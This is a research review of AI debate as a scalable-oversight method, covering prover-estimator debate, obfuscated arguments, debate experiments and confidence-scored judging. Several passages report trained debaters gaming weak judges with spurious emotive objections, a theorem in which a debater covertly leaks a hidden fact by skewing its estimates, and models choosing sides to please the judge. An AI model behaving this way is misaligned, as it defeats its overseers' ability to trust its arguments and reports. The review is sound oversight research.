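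Barnes and Christiano's worked examples show that such arguments exist, but not how often a capable debater could find one. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. Short arguments meet this condition, as do arguments that fail only if many of their steps are false. They thought that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, from the British government institute UK AISI, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate needs.

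### Asking Bob for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the parts are to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are off. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
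2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
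4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2.
5. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice earns or loses the gap between that decision and Bob's probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so if Alice exposes a lie late, Bob loses more than he gained from it earlier.

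In the 100-step argument with one false step that nobody can locate, Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. This gives each step a 99% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She can pick a step and say that 99% is too low. The judge agrees with her 99 times in 100, and she gains 0.01 each time. The other time she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero. Under the old rules, where Bob had to name the false step, she would have won 99% of the time.

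Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a large piece of software. He may not be able to find a bug, but he can say that untested code is likely to have some, and Alice then has to supply tests.

There is a proof that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. It starts with a Bob who gives every possibility the same probability. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the discrepancy. Only a limited number of adjustments are possible, so the finished Bob needs only a moderate amount of computing beyond Alice's. The bound on that amount grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. Nobody can carry out the adjustments in practice, because each one uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but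 training has to find him by other means.

### The price of Bob's doubts

Bob can make the same move against a sound argument, saying that one unknown step is false when all 100 are true. Alice can then pick any step and correctly say that 99% is too low a probability for it, but she earns only 0.01, so Bob loses almost nothing by denying a true conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. Let *ε* be the largest probability, over all the subclaims, that Bob is wrong about one of them. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, however the errors are combined,

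probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

In the 100-step argument, an error of 1% on each step is enough to change the conclusion for certain, so *ρ* is 100. Suppose instead the claim is that most of 99 studies found a drug effective, and 66 of them did. To overturn that claim, Bob has to get 17 of the 66 wrong. If he spreads the error evenly, he must be off by 17/66, or about 26%, on each, so *ρ* is about 4.

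The designers set *ρ* in advance, and it determines the stakes. With *ρ* = 4 and one round of splitting, the opening reward is worth up to 1/16. If Alice's claim is true, she earns on average:

| Alice's true argument | If Bob accepts the conclusion | If Bob denies it and spreads the doubt evenly |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps must hold | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Bob does better by denying the conclusion of the 100-step argument but worse by denying the conclusion of the 66 studies. The designers could raise *ρ* to 100 so that Bob wouldn't gain by denying either conclusion, but the opening reward would then fall to 1/10,000, leaving very little signal for training.

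If Alice can give a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. If she answers falsely some of the time, a good Bob can hold her average to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by telling the truth. The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments cause true claims to be rejected but don't cause false ones to be accepted.

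The 2025 version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability in terms of the probability of each subclaim given the others. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found the mistake and fixed it with the definition above, in a revision dated July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on a research forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes praised the mathematics but denied that it solved the 2020 examples. Those examples required a judge to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated doesn't do that. The guarantee also doesn't cover proofs in which every step must hold. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that claims with many independent pieces of evidence have stable arguments, but they are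 unsure whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

### How many errors it takes to overturn a conclusion

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same class of arguments with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with that one. After *d* rounds the judge decides one simple subclaim, and Alice wins if she labeled it correctly.

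Suppose each subclaim has a weight, and any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight all the subclaims can have under this constraint, and it equals the *ρ* of the stability condition. In the 100-step argument, any single error overturns the conclusion, so every step has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 100. With 66 favourable studies out of 99, overturning the conclusion takes 17 errors, so each favourable study has a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies were favourable, one error would be enough, and the sensitivity would be 50.

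Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to these weights. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most *ρ*, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even if he has no idea which they are. After *d* rounds, the judge catches Alice with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, Alice's chance of losing when her claim is false may be as low as 1 in 64. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, so one defeat proves her wrong, but one win has a likelihood ratio that may be as low as 64/63. If she wins 293 debates in a row about the same claim, the ratio is at least 100, and the judge has decided 293 simple questions. With 99 subclaims at each split, the whole argument would contain 970,299 such questions.

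In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that neither debater can do better by being dishonest, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best reply depends on how Alice lies, and he has to be trained against her. That protocol also keeps Alice honest only on average over many questions, whereas Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question.

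Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box that a debater can consult but not look inside. The proof lets Bob help the judge as much as he can, but assumes that he and the judge learn whether a step is true only by having it judged. For the 100-step argument, being right 95% of the time takes at least 90 judgements. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problems Alice sets. The result makes precise Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws.

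### Correct verdicts that carry something extra

Even when a judge reaches the right verdict, Alice's choice of arguments can affect what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She therefore picks the evidence of danger that also suggests neglect, and Bob has no false claim to attack.

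They show with a small calculation how a correct answer can carry extra information. A list has two halves, one of which contains three times as many marked entries as the other, and the task is to find any marked entry. A random search returns one from the richer half 75% of the time, so an observer who sees the answer also learns something about which half is richer. If Alice picks the entry herself and the judge believes it came from a random search, she can make the judge 75% confident that the half she chooses is the richer one. The judge is then making the same mistake as the naive buyer who thinks the seller's three signs were drawn at random.

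Their main result is a theorem, and they ran no experiments with models or people. In their debate, Alice works through a long computation and estimates the probability of each step's outcome. Bob can challenge any estimate, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling that step many times. Alice also knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and she signals which value is correct by shifting all her estimates slightly up or down.

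How far Alice can shift her estimates without really affecting the verdict depends on how sensitive the final answer is to changes in the steps. In the least sensitive case the theorem covers, she can shift every estimate by up to 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what exact estimates would give. The information she reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the judge could work out most of the hidden fact. With a shift that small, the theorem guarantees a large leak only after on the order of 2400², or about 5.8 million, steps.

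Holland and colleagues also let Bob add up Alice's errors over a window of recent steps. Honest errors partly cancel, while shifts in one direction accumulate. An unbiased Alice who defends a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice who shifts her estimates by more than a set amount wins at most 1 time in 150. Longer windows catch smaller shifts, but the judge has to audit every step in the window. Even a single ordinary challenge is far beyond any human judge, since it takes about 20 million samples in the steadiest case. The theorem also measures how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not whether it would change a reader's mind.

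### When the players or the judge fall short

The two protocols against obfuscation rely on skilled play to different degrees. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice is safe against any Bob, but a dishonest Alice fails only if Bob has learned a good reply. If his training lags behind hers, she earns rewards for false answers, and her success is no longer evidence that she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In a reply to a reader of the announcement, Irving added that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments he can't defend against.

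In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions, beginning with the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They updated Bob on every iteration and Alice on every fifth, and used larger commercial models as the judge. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no information, rather than learning to be truthful. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain this failure. But the experiment can't rule out that stronger models would do better, because the ones it trained were so small, and some failed even to state a valid probability.

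In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to follow a fixed procedure, but Alice needs a stable argument for each true claim and the right answer to every part of it. An honest Alice who makes mistakes will lose some debates in which her claim is true. The judge must also be able to tell whether her subclaims, if true, would settle the question.

Both protocols treat the judge's decisions on the smallest questions as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption and consider a person who checks a single AI's argument piece by piece. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to survive, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, and a tired reviewer has less attention for each check.

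If the judge is wrong about even 1% of simple questions, at random, an honest Alice would win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. On average she would lose about 3, while a dishonest Alice would lose at least 7. The judge could still tell them apart by allowing a few losses and running more debates.

Running more debates doesn't help if the judge's errors are systematic. A reader of the 2025 announcement asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable, since Alice writes the subclaims and can word them to her advantage. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to get the answer people would reach by judging every part of an argument. If their bias makes that answer wrong, a perfectly played debate will reach the same wrong answer.

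## Language models selected to win reading-comprehension debates

Theorems about debate assume players who make the best use of every turn. Real language models don't, so only experiments can show whether the more persuasive ones also leave a judge better informed. In early experiments, short debates about reading passages failed to make judges more accurate, and a 2023 study that got good results with skilled human debaters got none with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 study, told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models good enough at debating for results to start to show. The team's models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused much of the experiment's design.

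### A story the judge hasn't read

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) and kept only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For each question they used the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In each round, each copy wrote its argument without seeing the other's argument for that round. The judge, either a person or another model, saw the question, the two answers and a transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story.

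The debaters could quote from the story. A program compared each quotation with the text and labelled exact matches as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

For comparison, some judges answered without help, and others questioned a consultant that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
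|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With the model judge, these accuracies give consultants a truth advantage of 8 points and debaters one of 52. With human judges, the advantages were 56 and 76 points. A debater's victory had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 (76/24) with the model judge and 7.3 (88/12) with human judges.

A model that read the story itself got 92.5% right, so debate made up for much, but not all, of the accuracy the model judge lost by not reading it. Human judges came closer to matching readers. They got 88% right after only hearing a debate, and Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to get at least 89%. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds didn't improve their accuracy. When they chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly, often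 by quoting the wrong passages.

### Persuasiveness without an answer key

To study what happens as debaters improve, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 drafts of each argument and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. GPT-4-Turbo hadn't read the story when it chose, so it couldn't favour drafts for being accurate.

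The debaters then played a tournament and received Elo ratings. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76% of their debates, and one rated 400 points above should win 91%. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge sided with. Each pair of debaters argued both answers to every question, so neither could gain by drawing the easier side.

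The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for arguing for right answers and one for arguing for wrong ones. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for right answers, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

A debater can become more persuasive without making its judge more accurate, because accuracy depends on the gap between the debater's ratings when arguing for and against the truth. Suppose its rating is 50 when it argues for the truth and −50 when it argues against it. If it debates a copy of itself, the honest copy has a 100-point lead and wins 64% of the time. If both ratings rise by 100 points, the debater will beat its old opponents more often, but the judge will still be right 64% of the time because the lead is unchanged. If the truthful rating rises by 200 points and the other by 100, the lead grows to 200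 points and the judge's accuracy rises to 76%.

In a test of this on 400 new questions, each debater faced a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, including when the judge was a different model from the one that had picked the drafts.

Consultants, by contrast, benefited more from picking among more drafts when they were wrong than when they were right, so the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers' training already makes models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so their arguments for incorrect answers have more room to improve.

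### Why picking the best draft can help

Anyone who learns that an argument is the best of sixteen drafts has reason to discount it, just as they would discount the highest of ten measurements. In a debate, the judge may not need to know about the drafts, because selection makes both sides' arguments look stronger than they are.

Suppose each draft's strength is normally distributed random noise, plus 1 if the answer it supports is true. The judge in a debate sides with the stronger argument. The judge in a consultancy accepts any argument with a strength above 0.5, which is the best threshold if the consultant writes only one draft.

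| Drafts each speaker writes | Judge's accuracy in consultancy | Judge's accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 16 | 50% | 91% |

With sixteen drafts, almost every consultant has one that scores above 0.5, so the consultancy judge accepts nearly everything. A judge who knew about the drafts could raise the threshold and be right 83% of the time. The debate judge gets more accurate without knowing about the drafts, because selection inflates both sides' scores equally and the comparison cancels the inflation. The best of sixteen normally distributed scores also varies less than a single score, so luck decides fewer debates.

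Under other assumptions, writing more drafts helps the honest side less or hurts it. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the honest side wins 73% of debates however many drafts both sides write. If the noise is normal but only the dishonest side can write sixteen drafts, the honest side wins about 25% of the time. The calculation also assumes that arguments for the truth are better on average, a difference that drafting cannot create.

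In Khan and colleagues' experiment, much of the judge's accuracy seems to have come from verified quotations. The judge was less accurate when debaters could not quote the story, since a debater with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. The judge did much better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The researchers kept the arguments because they made the debate more natural, but these results suggest that the judge learned mostly from the story and that the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. The more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations.

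Each debater quoted passages that favoured its answer, and the judge never saw the rest of the story. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can help a naive judge in a similar arrangement, where two opposed parties can both find the relevant facts and can't fake them.

### What early readers objected to

When the researchers announced their results on an AI safety forum, one reader complained that the abstract made the results sound too general, since they applied to only one set of questions and only to debaters who knew something the judge didn't. The researchers agreed. They said they had tried other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate hadn't improved on the judge's own answers. On collections of exam questions, a debater arguing for the wrong answer often conceded or pointed out its own mistakes. Another reader asked them to change "Leads"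 to "Led" in the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

The concessions point to another explanation for the truth advantage. Developers train models to be honest, so a model may argue badly for a falsehood because of its training rather than because falsehoods are hard to defend. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They tried a version of GPT-4 without this training, but it had great difficulty following instructions.

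A third reader had assumed "more persuasive" meant the researchers had trained the debaters against the judge, and was surprised that they had only picked among drafts. The researchers replied that picking among drafts approximates a moderate amount of training, but that actual training would optimize much more strongly for persuasiveness. One of them added that it wouldn't be surprising if people who knew they were debating before an AI judge found tactics that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

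When the researchers let debaters write 300 words per argument instead of 100, the debaters' ratings rose because the judge favoured length. The researchers then enforced a strict word limit. So the finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate depended on removing at least one easy way to be persuasive.

### Debaters trained against copies of themselves

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, addressed the objection about mild selection. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of question. In each debate against a copy of itself, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and training made it more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human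 verdicts, because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though half the consultants were wrong.

Training more than doubled the debater's win rate against other versions of itself, from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so the truth advantage rose by 8 points. The training did not use the correct answers. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, which went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

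By the end of training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. The debaters' success with the original judge correlated strongly with their success with GPT-4o (0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the original judge.

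To find out what made debate better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two arrangements in between. They measured the judge's accuracy with each, averaged over every stage of training:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The judge hears one consultant | 68% | 36 points |
| The judge rates a consultant for each answer separately, and the higher rating wins | 72% | 44 points |
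| The judge reads both consultants' speeches together | 75% | 50 points |
| The judge reads a debate, in which each side sees the other's speeches | 77% | 54 points |

Debate was nine points more accurate than consultancy. Seven of those points come from the judge hearing a case for each answer and comparing the two. At most two come from the debaters being able to reply, and part of that may reflect training, since only the debaters had trained against an opponent. Debates in which each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, were as accurate as debates with two speeches each.

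This result was unexpected because Irving and colleagues argued for debate on the grounds that a lie is easier to refute than to tell. But extra rounds didn't make Khan and colleagues' judges more accurate either, and weaker judges got worse. Refutation may matter more in training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs on mathematics, a weaker judge was easier to game, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for this.

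Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel 2026 study in which Wells and colleagues trained models on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Arnesen and colleagues' gains came from a small model and one kind of question, so stronger debaters might still learn to exploit the judge.

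### Judges who can see the whole problem

A judge who can't read the story depends on the debaters for facts. People will more often need to supervise an AI that reasons better than they do about facts that both can see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the questions were about a text that the judge couldn't see. Five tasks had questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic, graduate science and common misconceptions, with nothing hidden from the judge. The ninth used images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying ability each served as judge.

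Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. Debate had mixed results compared with a judge answering alone. When judges could not see the text, debate helped all but the weakest, though none did as well as when they read the text themselves.

When nothing was hidden from the judges, the weakest judge did worse after a debate than alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and worsened the performance of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models and no hidden text. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

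Kenton and colleagues also repeated the test of persuasiveness. All their debaters rated higher when arguing for the right answer, so this advantage wasn't limited to one set of stories. But it grew only slightly with the debater's overall rating when the text was hidden from the judge, and showed no clear trend otherwise. Picking the best of four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The ratings of its honest and dishonest copies rose by about the same amount.

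They call this mildly bad news for debate as a way to train models, since picking drafts is meant to stand in for training. They also suspect the judges were part of the problem, because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates.

### A side chosen by the speaker

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned each model an answer to defend. This gives judges the same even prior in debate and consultancy, and imitates the worst case, in which an AI argues equally well for anything. But assigning answers at random also removes the evidence that a model provides when it picks the answer it thinks is true.

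Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. In those consultancies, it was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. When a question has two equally likely answers, the model's choice alone is therefore evidence for its answer, with likelihood ratios of about 7.3, 5.3 and 2.4 respectively.

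A judge who doesn't know that the model chose its side can miss the evidence in that choice. Suppose a consultant chooses the right answer 84% of the time and convinces the judge 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, so its arguments have no truth advantage. The judge is right when a correct consultant succeeds (0.84 × 0.80) or a mistaken one fails (0.16 × 0.20), or about 70% of the time. Someone who ignored the arguments and accepted the consultant's choice would be right 84% of the time. If a coin toss decided the consultant's side, the same judge would be right 50% of the time, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the consultant's choice.

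Kenton and colleagues found that consultants who chose which side to argue convinced the judge about equally often whether they had chosen correctly or not. If a developer used those verdicts as rewards, a wrong answer would be about as likely to be rewarded as a correct one.

In other debates, one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other had to oppose it. Compared with consultancy, the judge was a little less likely to accept a correct choice and far more likely to reject an incorrect one. An opponent therefore helps with the questions the stronger model gets wrong, where a judge can add the most.

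In *Open consultancy* (2024), the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues that researchers had been comparing debate with too weak an alternative. He proposes training a consultant to choose whichever side it can defend most convincingly, then accepting its choice as the answer. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument against it on 80% of questions, a consultant that has learned what convinces the judge will choose the truth on those 80%, even if its only goal is to win.

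Roger adds that assigning sides discourages models from thinking. If the answer depends on a long calculation, an assigned debater has little reason to work through it openly, since half the time the result will help its opponent. A consultant that can choose its side does best to finish the calculation before choosing.

During training, however, the judge must not learn too much from which side the consultant chooses. A judge who noticed that the consultant usually chose the right side might accept every choice, and the consultant would then earn full reward whatever it argued. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each argument as if the side had been assigned by a coin flip.

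Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 reading-comprehension experiment, argued that how convincing an argument is can depend on whether the judge also hears the opposing one. He can write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. If falsehoods are as convincing as truths when unopposed, a consultant that chooses its own side can choose the falsehood every time.

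Roger later accepted a different limit in a forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. He sees a consultant's choice as a way to find out what a model believes, so the choice can't correct the model's mistakes. He also didn't think the 2024 tests could show whether a model trained to be as convincing as possible would keep arguing for what it believes. Gemini 1.5 Pro had received no such training, and its choices were its answers to the questions.

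### A critic who is free to agree

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues let both the solver and the critic take the side they preferred. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the judge could see each problem and the proposed solution. The critic was another copy of the model that wrote the solution.

They scored the judges out of 100 on recognising both correct and incorrect solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the three pairings of debater and judge where it helped, though one of these gains shrank to 7 when they simplified the judge's instructions. The solver's truth advantage rose by roughly 7 to 10 points, because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions.

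Most of this came from the critic's choice to agree or disagree and the reasons it gave at the start. Cutting all the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts. The judges who benefited scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so in effect they had adopted its verdict. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help in the programming pairings where the researchers tried it. The second consultant also defended a solution of its own, so the judge gained another advocate but no independent check.

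A critic's choice is useful only if the critic knows more than the judge. All the models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this didn't predict where debate would help. The judge also has to keep checking for itself. In one of the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% after hearing from a critic.

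Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they can't separate these conditions from the general ability of the models. They also measured only how well judges labelled solutions, not how the labels affect a model trained on them. In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and described the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

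### Arguing for what the model believes

If models argue better for what they believe, a judge could learn something about their beliefs even when the sides are assigned at random. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions five times each, reworded the questions, and dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording. That left 145 of 300 questions. The models then argued both sides, with a weaker model as judge.

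All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own opinion. This is an advantage for sincerity rather than truth, since nobody knows the right answers. The judge may have caused part of it. Across debates between different models, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that its own opinions influenced the verdicts. If the judge and the debaters shared those opinions, perhaps because developers train their models in similar ways, the debaters would have won more often when sincere even if they argued equally well for both sides.

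Before some of the exchanges, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model. The models often took the side that would suit the judge instead of the one they believed. Without a description of the judge, they rarely did. A speaker's choice of side therefore reveals its opinion only if it isn't trying to please the listener, since otherwise the choice mostly reflects what it thinks of the listener.

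The quality of the writing was no better a guide. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own opinion and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 usually judged the argument against the model's opinion to be clearer and more relevant, and found that it cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

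## Debates scored by the judge's confidence

Most of the experiments so far counted only which answer the judge picked, so a debater who left the judge 51% sure won as much as one who left the judge 99% sure. Scoring debaters by the judge's confidence separates these cases and lets a judge who has heard nothing conclusive report being unsure.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) described a protocol of this kind that researchers at New York University and the AI developer Anthropic were building. The judge is given a question with two possible answers, A and B. Two debaters who know more than the judge each argue for a different answer and support their factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as quotations or working code. The judge then states how likely each answer is to be right. If the judge is 75% confident in A, the debater for A gets a small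 positive reward and the debater for B gets a small negative one. The judge practises on questions with known answers and learns after each debate which answer was right.

Bowman wants the judge to stay at 50% when neither debater has made a complete case, even if one of them argued much better. He accepts that many debates will end undecided, as long as the confident verdicts are correct. Staying near 50% limits the damage from obfuscated arguments. A judge who can check very little of a long argument should stay close to 50%, so the debater gains almost nothing.

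### What the reward teaches

The simplest formula that fits this description is

reward = 2 × (judge's confidence in the debater's answer) − 1

A judge who is 75% confident in A gives A's debater +0.5 and the opponent −0.5, and a judge at 50% gives both 0. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used the judge's vote share as a reward, which works almost the same way. A solver with six of the judge's eight votes received 0.75, equivalent to +0.5 on the debate scale.

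When a calibrated judge reports 75% confidence, the favoured answer is right three times in four. In every four such debates, the debater with the true answer gains 0.5 three times and loses 0.5 once, for an average gain of 0.25. At 90% confidence the average gain is 0.64. The debater arguing for the truth gains on average whenever the judge learns anything, and gains more when the judge learns more.

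A calibrated judge also gives debaters a reason to look for real evidence. Suppose a speaker can find a supporting quotation 80% of the time for a true answer and 40% of the time for a false one. Seeing a quotation raises the judge's confidence in the answer from 50% to 67%, which earns the speaker +0.33. Both sides can adopt a confident tone equally easily, so it leaves the judge at 50% and earns nothing.

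Overconfidence alone doesn't reverse these incentives. If a judge reports 90% whenever the evidence supports 75%, the rewards grow to ±0.8 but still go to the true side three times in four. Anyone who relies on the 90% will be misled, though the debaters still learn to prefer the truth. The trouble starts when the judge's errors have a predictable direction, such as towards the longer argument:

| Judge | Reward to the favoured side | How often the favoured side is right | Average reward for the true side |
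|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, reports 75% | +0.5 | 75% | +0.25 |
| Overconfident, reports 90% | +0.8 | 75% | +0.40 |
| Reports 75% for the longer argument | +0.5 | 50% | 0 |

The third judge rewards only length. In a debate, this bias may cancel out. Suppose length multiplies a judge's odds in a debater's favor by 3, and the honest debater's evidence does the same. If only the dishonest debater writes at length, the judge's confidence in the truth stays at 50%. Once both debaters have learned to write at length, it rises to 75%.

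A bias that helps only one side doesn't cancel out. If a judge finds a false answer so intuitive that they start at odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, the same evidence leaves them still favouring it 3 to 1. The honest debater loses 0.5 every time, and debaters who can choose their answers will learn to choose the false one.

One side can also have an advantage because of its role. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the critic that learned to win with spurious objections always gained when the judge rejected a solution, and it spoke last. It learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then denounce it in strong emotive language in its final turn. The weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose. A bias against every solution lowers the solver's rewards for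 correct and incorrect solutions alike, so training can still favour correct ones if the judge rejects them a little less often.

After Bowman's talk, a listener suggested that optimal debaters would learn to hide their mistakes in the judge's blind spots. Bowman replied that he was thinking of a small group of highly trained judges, and that he expected careful people to learn to avoid a fallacy if opponents kept pointing it out. He said that if some flaws in human reasoning can't be trained away, the method doesn't work and people shouldn't rely on it.

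Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, tried the protocol with versions of the language model Claude 2. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and its reward was the difference between the scores that the judge model gave the two answers. That difference is the log-odds, so a debater received 1.1 if the judge was 75% confident in its answer and 4.6 if the judge was 99% confident. This rule gives a much larger reward than the simple formula for making a confident judge nearly certain.

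The judge model trained alongside the debaters on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from judging arguments better. Judges weren't clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The experiment used only one kind of question, and Bowman considered it unresolved whether a judge trained on checkable subjects would do well on unfamiliar ones.

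### A price for the judge's final belief

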